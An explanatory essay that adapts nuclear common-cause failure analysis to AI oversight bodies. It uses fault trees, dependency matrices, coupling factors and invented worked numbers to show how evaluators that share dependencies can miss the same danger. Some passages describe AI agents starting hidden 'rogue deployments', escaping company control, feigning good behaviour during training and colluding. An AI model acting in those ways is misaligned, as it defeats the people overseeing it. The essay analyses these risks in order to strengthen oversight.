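# Common-cause failure analysis of AI oversight bodies

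## Redundant safety checks and the bodies that oversee AI

Common-cause failure analysis is a branch of reliability engineering that studies how redundant safety equipment can fail all at once because of something the units share. Two emergency generators may draw on the same contaminated fuel, or one technician may set three pressure sensors to the same wrong value. Nuclear engineers have studied such failures since the 1970s and built models, checklists and databases for them.

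The organisations that check frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models and the products that run on them) are in a similar position. A developer's own safety staff test a new model, an outside firm under contract and a government institute may also test it, and a regulator may read the results. Each can catch problems that another misses, but they give less protection the more often they all miss the same problem.

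### Redundancy and the joint miss rate

Redundancy means having more than one way to do the same safety job, so that the job still gets done when one of them fails. A plant that needs one cooling pump and installs two has redundancy. An oversight body is any organisation or team, inside or outside the developer, that checks an AI system for dangers. It adds redundancy only where another body checks for the same dangers. If one tester covers cyberattacks and another covers biological weapons, they cover more dangers together, but neither backs up the other.

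Defence in depth is a related idea that uses successive layers of protection, each of which should hold if the one before it fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. Oversight bodies form such layers when, for instance, a regulator reviews a model that the developer's team has already approved.

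A body misses a danger when the danger is present and the body fails to detect it. The body's miss rate is the share of dangers it misses, and a group's joint miss rate is the share that every body in the group misses.

Take four imaginary bodies: a developer's safety team, a contracted tester, a government institute and a regulator. Each misses one danger in five, a miss rate of 0.2. The figure is an invention for illustration, as are all the worked numbers that follow from it, and it says nothing about how well any real body performs. Let A, B, C and D stand for a miss by the team, the tester, the institute and the regulator. The probability that all four miss a given danger is

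Pr(A, B, C and D) = Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) × Pr(C | A, B) × Pr(D | A, B, C)

where Pr(B | A) is the probability that the tester misses a danger that the team has already missed, and so on down the line. This equation always holds. What varies is the size of the last three terms.

If the bodies are independent, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others miss. Every term is then 0.2, and the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, so all four miss 16 of every 10,000 dangers. If the bodies are completely dependent, so that the others miss whatever the team misses, the last three terms are all 1 and the joint miss rate is 0.2. All four then miss 2,000 of every 10,000 dangers, 125 times as many, and the three outside bodies add nothing. Partial dependence can produce a wide range of rates between these two. For example, if each later body catches half of what all the earlier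 ones missed, the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, about sixteen times the rate under independence.

Each body's own miss rate is 0.2 in all of these cases, so an analyst cannot determine which case holds from records of how each body performs by itself, however good those records are. The joint miss rate can also be lower than it would be under independence. It would be zero if the team and the tester each always caught the fifth of dangers that the other missed.

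The more safety layers there are, the more it matters whether their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more redundant parts, at or near the same time, from one shared cause. Oversight bodies would have such a failure if several of them missed the same danger for the same reason, perhaps because they all relied on the same faulty test. Some joint misses are coincidences, including the 16 in 10,000 that get past four independent bodies, and common-cause analysis is an attempt to estimate how many more result from shared causes. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) observes that human checks and balances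 also fail when enough people coordinate or share a blind spot, and that institutional oversight makes a system more stable mainly by making it harder for one party to fail silently.

### What counts as a missed catastrophic risk

Here, a missed catastrophic risk is a danger in an AI system that no oversight body identifies before it causes serious harm. A danger first identified after the harm still counts as missed. So does one that nobody looked for, because the reason it was missed makes no difference to the people harmed. Finding a danger but failing to stop it is a different kind of failure, which depends on the body's powers over the system.

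The miss rate does not account for false alarms, so a body that declared every system dangerous would have a miss rate of zero and would be useless. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a proposal for grading the independence of AI audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) therefore ask that auditors whose performance has been measured report their false-flag rate along with their detection rate.

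The joint miss rate applies only to dangers that exist, so it is not the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose, again for illustration, that one system in ten carries a danger of this kind. One system in 6,250 would then be released with a danger that nobody had identified if the four bodies were independent, compared with one in 50 if they were completely dependent. Whether serious harm followed would depend on further events.

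### Who checks frontier AI

Several kinds of organisation do the checking as of October 2026, and they examine different things.

| Body | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Developers' internal safety teams | Whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and whether safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough |
| METR, a non-profit tester | How long a task AI agents can complete on their own, and how they behave while doing it |
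| Irregular, a security company | How well models can carry out cyberattacks, and how well they withstand them |
| UK AI Security Institute | Capabilities for cyber, chemical and biological harm, and how well safeguards hold |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Capabilities that bear on national security, cyberattacks among them |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Whether providers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the EU's AI Act |
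| Outside auditors under measures in California and Illinois and under the White House accord of September 2026 | Developers' internal controls and whether they keep to their safety commitments |

Not every audit in the last row is compulsory, since the White House accord is voluntary.

The number of rows in a list like this overstates the number of independent checks, as the developers' own account of outside testing shows. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, internal teams usually first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors can then confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning, test the same claims by methods of their own choosing,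 or supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

These jobs differ a good deal in how much redundancy they add. An assessor who re-runs a developer's tests with identical prompts and scoring may well find a mistake in how the developer ran them, but will tend to inherit any flaw in their design. Reviewing the design may reveal that flaw, though the Forum concedes that such a review cannot catch errors that emerge only when the tests are run. Using separate methods offers the best chance of an independent check. An assessor brought in to cover biology because the developer has no biologists may be the only one checking that area, and so may add no redundancy.

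Counting a body that does not test for a danger makes the joint miss rate look too low. In the running example, suppose that only the developer's team and the contracted tester test for a particular danger, while the institute and the regulator concentrate on other matters. The last two bodies then have a miss rate of 1 for that danger. Even if the first two are independent of each other, the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.04, which is 25 times the 0.0016 obtained by assuming that all four test for it independently.

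Outside scrutiny is also more limited than the number of organisations involved suggests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so under private contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues advocate stronger outside audits, which gives them a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of current ones, but the Forum, which represents the companies under scrutiny, also describes a young field with few organisations able to do rigorous work. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale of assurance, on which the best current practice reaches only the lowest level and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

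### Where the nuclear method came from

The nuclear industry encountered the problem of redundancy when it tried to estimate the probability of a reactor accident. It used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident into events, gives each a probability and combines them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, as the first full-scope use of these techniques. The study relied on fault trees, logic diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that produce it. It devoted a separate appendix to shared failures, which engineers then called common-mode failures.

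Tom Wellock, the agency's historian, recounts in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that officials of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Commission's staff led the three-year study, which improved on earlier fault trees but had limited data to put into them. Its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. In 1977 the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. His committee praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and faulted the summary for ignoring the uncertainty in its estimates. The NRC accepted the findings, and its staff grew wary of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, in 1979. Small losses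 of coolant and operator error both contributed to it, and the study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. PRA came back into use, now mainly as a way to find weak points.

The study's logic held up under criticism, but the data did not support the confidence expressed in its summary. This history should trouble anyone who wants a reassuring number for AI oversight.

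Work specifically on shared failures began in the same period. In 1975 the engineer Karl Fleming introduced the beta factor, the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause that disables the whole group. *Common-Cause Failure Considerations in Predicting HTGR Cooling System Reliability* (Fleming and Hannaman, 1976) covers shared failures in the cooling systems of a General Atomic gas-cooled reactor design. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, issued a joint procedure in 1988, which the NRC updated in 1998 as NUREG/CR-5485.

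### Earlier applications to AI

One general web query and two queries of a preprint archive found no full common-cause analysis of AI oversight bodies, though they did find work on related questions. Three queries are too few to establish that no such analysis exists.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies PRA to AI systems themselves, but acknowledges that PRA typically draws on historical failure data and well-understood behaviour, while AI systems behave in novel ways and in settings that change quickly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that the classical method assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system might fail. Dung and Mai address shared failure more directly. They compare seven alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave safely) against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that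 the techniques share many of these conditions. Their comparison is theoretical and leaves out safety evaluations and governance.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) reports that 47 of the 480 AI incidents in its data (9.8%) breached two or more regulatory frameworks at once, and concludes that having several regulators does not provide a safety net by default. That conclusion is plausible, but the figures cannot give a joint miss rate because they count the rules an incident broke, not the regulators that looked for the danger beforehand and failed to see it.

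The nearest precedent is the audit scheme of Ghanem and Al-Bander. They apply the beta factor to an AI agent and a second AI agent that audits it, reasoning that two agents from the same model family will tend to miss the same faults. In one of their cases, a company's internal audit team uses the second agent. They assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses come from the shared cause, and that the team reports 60% of what the auditor catches. On those assumptions, the audit reveals only 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and that left a record the auditor could read. Other plausible values give results between 2.0% and 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander say they assumed these values and did not measure them. Their model includes the human team only through its probability of reporting, so it leaves out any faults the team might detect itself. It remains an open question what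 happens when the checkers are organisations of people, each with its own tests, access and staff.

### The steps of the procedure

NUREG/CR-5485 supplies an order of work that an analyst can carry over to that case.

1. **Logic model.** The analyst states the unwanted event and sets out which combinations of failures produce it. In the running example the event is that all four bodies miss the same danger.
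2. **Common-cause groups.** The analyst decides which parts one shared cause could defeat together. In a power plant, according to the NRC, these are usually components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For oversight bodies, the equivalents would be such things as shared tests or shared access to the developer.
3. **Parameters and data.** The analyst chooses a model of shared failure, such as the beta factor, and estimates its parameters from records of past failures.
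4. **Quantification.** The analyst puts the estimates into the logic model, calculates the probability of the unwanted event and looks for the causes that contribute most to it.

The arithmetic in the last step is easy. The second and third steps determine where the estimate for the four bodies falls between 0.0016 and 0.2, and mistakes in those steps can make it too high or too low. NRC staff have warned that uncertainty in modelling the groups can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. Most AI oversight bodies are a few years old, so the grouping has to start from what is known about how they work and what each one gets from the others.

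## Mapping dependencies and drawing the fault tree

Redundant equipment in a power plant relies on supporting systems such as electricity and cooling water. If two pumps draw on the same electricity supply, losing it stops both, however reliable each pump is. Before drawing a fault tree, nuclear analysts therefore record these dependencies in a dependency matrix, a table with the systems as rows and their supports as columns.

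Suppose a plant has three emergency pumps, two driven by electric motors and one by a steam turbine. Only the motor-driven pumps have a mark in the column for AC power, so a blackout leaves the steam pump working. But if the controls of all three run on the same batteries, each pump has a mark under battery power, and losing the batteries could stop all of them. The steam pump, which the designers added to guard against a blackout, would then share a support with the pumps it backs up. Supports may also depend on other supports. If the backup generators need those batteries to start, the analyst adds a row for the generators and marks that dependency.

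### What oversight bodies rely on

In a matrix for AI oversight, the rows are the oversight bodies and the columns are what they need to check a model. The seven obvious candidates for columns are access to the model, documents from the developer, test environments, grading models (AI models that score the answers), funds, staff, and legal triggers (rules that require a check). The table below covers five of these and names the supplier in each cell.

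| Body | Model access | Developer documents | Test environments | Funds | Legal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own safety teams | Own company | Own company | Own company, at times with outside experts | Own company | EU Code of Practice, if the company has signed it |
| METR | Developers | Developers | METR and others | Donors; developers supply tokens | None for its 2026 pilot, which used negotiated agreements |
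| Apollo Research, a tester that looks for scheming by models | Developers | Unknown | Its own methods | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers | Unknown | Unknown | UK government | Unknown |
| European AI Office | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | European Commission | EU AI Act |

The documents behind this table lack the information needed to fill in the grading model and staff columns for any outside body. This gap is serious because two testers could use the same grading model without knowing it. "Unknown" here means only that the information is missing, whereas an empty cell in a plant's matrix normally means that an engineer looked for a dependency and found none. An analyst who read "unknown" as independence would overstate the evidence that the bodies are separate.

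The model-access column has the clearest pattern, since every outside tester in the table gets its access from the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many evaluators have only "black-box" access, which lets them query a model and read its outputs but not examine its internal workings. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

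Charnock and colleagues make the term more concrete by proposing three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators have black-box access and minimal information about the model. At the middle level, they also have limited access to its internals and substantial information about it. At the highest level, they have full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information. The entry "Developers" in the table could refer to any of these levels.

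Outside testing also depends on developers, who influence its timing and scope, although the Frontier Model Forum maintains that developers choose the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results. Internal testing can also depend on outside specialists, who sometimes design tests for a developer's own use. If those specialists later assess the same model for someone else, the internal and external checks may share a blind spot even though two organisations carried them out.

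### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's row is the fullest because METR has described its inputs in some detail. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their companies' control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they use those models internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

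METR produced some of the evidence itself. It tested the agents' capabilities on four of its own benchmarks and two from elsewhere, and gave the agents eight open-ended challenges. The Frontier Model Forum describes METR's tasks and criteria as distinct from those that developers typically use. The companies supplied other evidence, including private reports of incidents and statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If such a statement were wrong, METR and any other body that relied on it could make the same mistake.

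Greater access therefore affects the matrix in two ways. It gives an outside body a better chance of finding a danger, but it may also increase the amount of evidence that only the developer can supply. The second effect does not justify reducing access. Charnock and colleagues point out that without access before release, evaluators can test only the commercial product, whose safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do.

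Financial dependence is weaker in METR's case. METR's *Featured Research* web page states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have provided access and tokens (the units of text by which they usually charge for using a model). Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR on the pilot, describes work on negotiating the pilot's agreements. A company that took part by agreement could presumably decline to do so again, so the legal-trigger column matters even for a tester that takes no fees.

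### What a network graph adds

A network graph shows the same information as points, called nodes, with an arrow from each supplier to each body that relies on it. A supplier that many bodies rely on is easier to spot in a graph than in a table, and so is a chain in which one body relies on a second that relies on a third.

The developer is an obvious example of the first pattern. METR may be another, because it supplies other overseers as well as checking models itself. It partners with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. It has also released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests, as open-source software, and at least one government unit uses it. A fault in Hawk could distort results at both METR and that unit, even if they ran different tests. METR does not name the unit, so an analyst knows that the arrow exists but not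 which unit it points to. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) also describes a plan for each of the organization's main lines of work to feed into both company risk management and government risk tracking.

Such a map has a precedent in nuclear safety. The NRC sponsored a trial of digraph-matrix analysis, a method based on directed graphs, on a reactor's high-pressure injection system. It chose a plant that earlier fault-tree work had covered so that it could compare the results.

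But a plain graph does not show how strong a tie is. The arrow from a developer to a tester with no other access to an unreleased model looks the same as the arrow from METR to a government office that occasionally asks it for advice. The graph also does not show whether a body has a substitute for a source it depends on. METR used public information as well as what the companies told it, so losing one source would not necessarily have left it with nothing. An analyst can therefore use the number of arrows leaving a node to decide where to look first, but that number is a poor measure of how much risk passes through the node.

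The graph should also cover one model at a time. Four developers supplied evidence to METR, but bad evidence from one would not normally affect METR's assessment of another's model. A single map of the whole industry would mix up failures that can happen together with failures that merely involve the same organisation.

### From the map to the tree

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, called the top event, and uses logic gates to connect it to its causes on the levels below. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below the gate happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does.

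For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies conditional probabilities, as for the joint miss rate. For an OR gate with two inputs, the analyst adds the two probabilities and subtracts the probability that both events happen, which the sum has counted twice, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's course slides, *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (2016).

In the running example, the top event is that all four bodies miss a danger that is present, so the tree leaves out failures to act on a finding. Suppose that the three outside bodies all rely on the developer for the model and the documents they examine, and that the developer sometimes gives them unrepresentative evidence. It might, for instance, supply a version of the model that differs from the one it releases. This need not involve any intent to mislead. The Frontier Model Forum notes that re-running a developer's tests may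 require a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to obtain. The tree then looks like this:

- All four bodies miss the danger (AND gate)
  - The developer's team misses it
  - The contracted tester misses it (OR gate)
    - The developer gives the outside bodies unrepresentative evidence
    - The tester misses it for reasons of its own
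  - The government institute misses it (OR gate)
    - The developer gives the outside bodies unrepresentative evidence
    - The institute misses it for reasons of its own
  - The regulator misses it (OR gate)
    - The developer gives the outside bodies unrepresentative evidence
    - The regulator misses it for reasons of its own

Unrepresentative evidence appears three times in the tree but is one event. If it occurs in the tester's branch, it also occurs in the institute's and the regulator's. Most of the error in a falsely reassuring answer comes from treating the three appearances as independent events.

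### The worked example

These numbers are again invented for illustration. The developer gives the outside bodies unrepresentative evidence with probability 0.05, in which case all three miss the danger. Otherwise each misses it with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The developer's team also misses it with probability 0.2, whatever evidence the outside bodies receive.

Each outside body's miss rate is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. An analyst who knew only the four miss rates and assumed independence would calculate a joint miss rate of 0.2 × 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.0028.

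The tree gives a different result. Let A stand for a miss by the developer's team, as before, and U for unrepresentative evidence. Let b, c and d stand for misses by the tester, the institute and the regulator for reasons of their own. The top event is then

A and (U or b) and (U or c) and (U or d)

Each of the three brackets offers two ways to fail, which makes eight combinations. Seven of them include U. But U by itself is enough to satisfy all three brackets, so in those seven the analyst can drop b, c and d. What remains is

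(A and U) or (A and b and c and d)

These are the two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event:

1. The developer's team misses the danger, and the developer gives the outside bodies unrepresentative evidence.
2. The developer's team misses the danger, and the tester, the institute and the regulator each miss it for reasons of their own.

The first has a probability of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the second has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016. Both happen with probability 0.00008. The rule for OR gates therefore gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.0016 − 0.00008 = 0.01152. This is about four times the 0.0028 that the same miss rates would give if the misses were independent.

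The cut sets also show which improvements would help most. Halving the probability of unrepresentative evidence reduces the joint miss rate by 43%, to about 0.0066. Halving the rate at which the tester misses dangers for reasons of its own reduces it by only 7%, to about 0.0108, because most joint misses come from unrepresentative evidence, which would cause any tester to miss the danger. Halving the miss rate of the developer's team halves the joint miss rate, because both cut sets include a miss by the team.

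These results depend heavily on how the analyst draws the tree. The example assumes that the developer's team always has good evidence. If the team worked from the same unrepresentative version, perhaps because the developer changed the model after testing, unrepresentative evidence would be a minimal cut set by itself, and the joint miss rate would rise to about 0.052.

The example also assumes that bad evidence makes a miss certain. Suppose instead that it raises each outside body's chance of a miss to 0.6, with the three still independent of one another. The joint miss rate is then about 0.0037. The strength of the tie, which the network graph left out, changes the answer here by a factor of three. An ordinary fault tree handles such partial effects awkwardly because its events either happen or do not. A Bayesian network, a graph that attaches conditional probabilities to its links, can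 represent them directly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends such networks for making causal structure explicit and updating estimates as evidence arrives, but warns that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them.

### An earlier fault tree for AI catastrophe

Fault trees for AI risk are at least ten years old. Barrett and Baum (2016) drew one in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* for a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. They considered only systems that become superintelligent by repeatedly improving themselves.

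Their top event requires six conditions to hold together, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. For an AI to gain decisive power over humanity, such a system must be possible, somebody must build the first self-improving AI, and attempts to contain it must fail. For it to then use that power unsafely, human attempts to make its goals safe must fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting unsafely.

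Barrett and Baum could not determine which type of gate to use in one part of the tree. They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into an AI before it starts improving itself, including a catch-all for any others. If any one measure is enough for safety, all four must fail before safety fails, so the gate is an AND. If safety needs all four, a single failure is enough, so the gate is an OR. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested that an analyst could work through each possibility, perhaps giving each a probability.

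The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter more than any of the numbers. For example, if four measures each fail independently with probability 0.2, an AND gate gives a failure probability of 0.0016 and an OR gate gives about 0.59.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities for the events. Their variables are either true or false, because they judged many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research, and they left real-number values to future work. They argued that researchers should still try to estimate these quantities, carefully, and that even an unquantified tree could show where the main uncertainties lie. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still primarily qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios.

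Oversight has only a small part in Barrett and Baum's model, where boards that review risky research appear as an intervention that could make some events less likely. Barrett and Baum acknowledge that a board might misjudge a project, overlook a secret one or lack authority over research in another country. But the tree has no branches for these failures, so it cannot show whether several boards would overlook the same project. The tree also repeats some types of failure, such as a mistake in the underlying theory, for each approach to making an AI's goals safe. Anyone who assigns probabilities to the tree will have to decide whether a mistake in one approach makes a mistake in another more likely.

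### Known dependencies and the remainder

Unrepresentative evidence could go into the tree because the analyst could name the dependency. Nuclear analysts treat other shared failures separately, using ratio models such as the beta factor to estimate how often parts fail together without naming every cause. The course slides show support and dependency analysis as a separate step from common-cause analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, likewise has separate chapters on common-cause models, support systems, and equipment that reactors at the same site share.

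The separation prevents double counting. Suppose unrepresentative evidence caused six of ten recorded joint misses. If the tree already includes unrepresentative evidence as an event, the analyst should fit the ratio model to the other four. Fitting it to all ten would count the six twice and overstate the joint miss rate. Leaving unrepresentative evidence out of both the tree and the ratio model would understate it.

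Engineers are now applying a similar division to human error, which is more relevant to oversight bodies than pump failures are. In slides, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) splits a human failure into an independent part, a part due to known causes shared with other failures, and a part due to unknown shared causes. The analyst adds the two dependent parts to the fault tree as new events. The method is still under development. EPRI reports no technical flaws that would rule it out, but wants a clearer account of its technical basis and is using industry pilot projects to help resolve open review findings.

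For the four imaginary bodies, the remainder could easily matter more than the dependency already in the tree. The figure of 0.0115 assumes that the bodies' other misses are independent. If the three outside bodies' other misses always coincided, the joint miss rate would be 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048. If those bodies also missed everything the developer's team missed, it would again be 0.2. To find where the true figure lies between 0.0115 and 0.2, analysts would need to look for undocumented causes that the bodies share.

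## Types of shared cause

A list of the forms that shared causes have taken before makes it easier to look for undocumented ones. The US nuclear industry has built one from its own failures. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read plants' failure reports, pick out events in which one cause affected several parts, and enter them in a database with records from 1980 onwards. Their coding manual is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007).

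### How analysts code a nuclear event

An event enters the database as a common-cause failure if it meets four criteria:

1. Two or more parts failed, performed poorly, or had a defect that would have made them fail when needed.
2. The failures came close enough together to put the safety job in doubt.
3. They resulted from a single shared cause and a coupling factor, which is a feature that the parts had in common and through which the cause could reach them all.
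4. The fault lay inside the parts, whose boundaries the analyst had defined beforehand.

The fourth criterion keeps out failures of shared equipment, such as a common power supply, which belong in the fault tree.

The cause explains why a part failed, and the coupling factor explains why others failed with it. In the manual's example, a pump fails because of high humidity. Humidity is the proximate cause, the condition that investigators can readily identify. A maintenance crew may have left the pump's control cabinet badly sealed, which made the pump vulnerable (a "conditioning event"), and a steam leak may then have made the room humid (a "trigger event"). The root cause is the basic reason for the failure, and correcting it can prevent a recurrence. Plants' reports often don't identify the root cause, so the database usually records the proximate cause.

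If the same crew had left three cabinets unsealed, the crew would be a coupling factor. More careful sealing would make each pump fail less often, whereas assigning the pumps to different crews would make them less likely to all fail together.

Analysts also score the timing of the failures, their confidence that the cause was shared, and the degree to which each part was impaired.

| Score | Timing, for hidden failures | Shared cause | Impairment of each part |
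|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The second part had no successful test or use between the two failures | The cause appears to be the same | Complete failure |
| 0.5 | It had one | The report doesn't state a common cause, but the underlying reason seems to be the same | Partial loss of function |
| 0.1 | It had two | The causes differ, but there is some sign of a common underlying reason | Slight loss of function |

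A hidden failure, such as a standby pump that will not start, goes unnoticed until a test or an emergency. If the second part worked more than twice between the first part's failure and its own, the event does not count as a common-cause failure. For failures that are noticed at once, analysts score timing by the hours between them. They can also score impairment as 0.01, for a fault too small to matter much, or as zero.

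One of the manual's worked examples comes from the Limerick 1 reactor, where tests in April 2000 found that 12 of 14 safety relief valves opened at too high a pressure because corrosion had bonded two internal parts in each. All twelve had the same design, which was the coupling factor. They failed in the same round of tests and for the same reason, so the event scores 1.0 for both timing and shared cause. But each valve scores only 0.1 for impairment, because it still opened fairly close to the pressure limit. A record that only counted twelve failed valves would have made the event look far worse than it was.

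Because the scores rest on judgement, a second analyst at the laboratory reviews every coded event, and a subcontractor elsewhere verifies the results.

### Five groups of causes

The database now sorts causes into five groups. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how often each group produces multiple failures. The third column below adds an invented example from AI oversight.

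| Cause group | In a power plant | In an oversight body | Share of failures that are multiple, compared with all causes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Wear, internal corrosion, drifting settings | A test loses its value because models have seen the questions | About 50% lower |
| Design | Errors in design, manufacture or installation | A test cannot reveal the danger it is meant to find | 40–80% higher |
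| Environment | Heat, vibration, debris | A release date leaves too little time for testing | About 2–3 times higher |
| Human | Accidental actions, poor maintenance, faulty or neglected procedures | An assessor misreads a result | Up to 25% lower |
| Other | Failure of a different part, unknown causes | A developer's records never arrive | About 80% lower |

The percentages are starting estimates, which Ma and colleagues adjust with data for particular kinds of equipment. For environmental causes, the adjusted figures range from no higher than the general figure to 1,500% higher.

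Nobody should apply these ratios to AI testers, but their order makes sense for organisations too. One assessor's slip normally affects one assessment, while a rushed release can affect every body that has to report before it.

These cause groups would sort oversight failures poorly because people do nearly all the oversight work. A badly designed test, an overlooked warning and a misunderstood contract could all go under "human". Ma and colleagues report a similar difficulty in plants, where the cause categories often do not match well with the deficiencies that regulators are assessing. Coupling factors are more useful for a young field because an analyst can look for them before anything has failed.

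### A checklist of coupling factors

The manual has eleven codes for coupling factors, grouped under hardware, operation and environment. The table gives each one a counterpart in AI oversight and a question that an analyst could answer from published reports, contracts or an oversight body's own records.

| Nuclear coupling factor | Counterpart among oversight bodies | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: same manufacturer | Grading models from the same developer | Which model scored the answers in each assessment, and who made it? |
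| Hardware: same installation | Test environments set up by the same contractor | Who built and configured each environment? |
| Hardware: same internal parts | Same benchmarks or scoring code | Which benchmarks and software does each report name? |
| Hardware: same system layout | Same route to the model | Which version did each body test, and through what kind of access? |
| Operation: same maintenance or test schedule | Same short period for testing | On what dates did each body start and finish? |
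| Operation: same maintenance or test procedure | Same method for checking that a test works | How did each body validate its tests before using them? |
| Operation: same maintenance or test staff | Same specialists repairing or validating tests | Who did that work for each body? |
| Operation: same operating procedure | Same definition of a dangerous result | Whose threshold did each body apply? |
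| Operation: same operating staff | Same assessors | Which people worked on more than one of the assessments? |
| Environment: same external conditions | Same commercial or political pressure | Who can end each body's funding, access or mandate? |
| Environment: same internal medium | Same evidence from the developer | Which of the developer's documents and statements did each body rely on? |

The last row has a parallel in the manual, which describes a plant where three of four service water pumps failed because the seawater carried abrasive particles. The pumps were separate machines, but they all took water from the same sea, as several oversight bodies may rely on one developer's evidence. An analyst who has already included bad evidence as an event in the fault tree should not count it again under this row.

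A shared feature shows that one cause could affect several bodies, but not that one has. The checklist can also exaggerate a tie. Two testers might use the same benchmark, but one might run it once while the other spends weeks finding out how to get the model's best performance. The second could then find a danger that the first missed. The checklist can also miss a tie, because two bodies with different tests may share a mistaken idea of what a dangerous model looks like, and no contract will mention it.

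Other parts of the translation are inexact because organisations are not machines. A benchmark is both a piece of equipment and a written procedure, so it could reasonably go in two rows. A regulator that has seen a clean report from the developer may also look less hard, which has no equivalent among pumps. Under the manual, that would be a cascade, in which one failure leads to another, and analysts should put known cascades in the fault tree.

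Timing is the hardest part of the analysis to apply to oversight bodies. Plants test their emergency generators every month, so analysts can count the successes between two failures. When an oversight body reports no danger, analysts usually can't count that as a success, because nobody knows whether there was a danger to find.

### Alignment techniques that might fail together

The nearest published exercise is the comparison by Dung and Mai of seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them.

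Three of the techniques train a model on feedback. The feedback comes from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from another model in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, which then learn from the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

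| Condition | Techniques it might defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models start feigning good behaviour early in development | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
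| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
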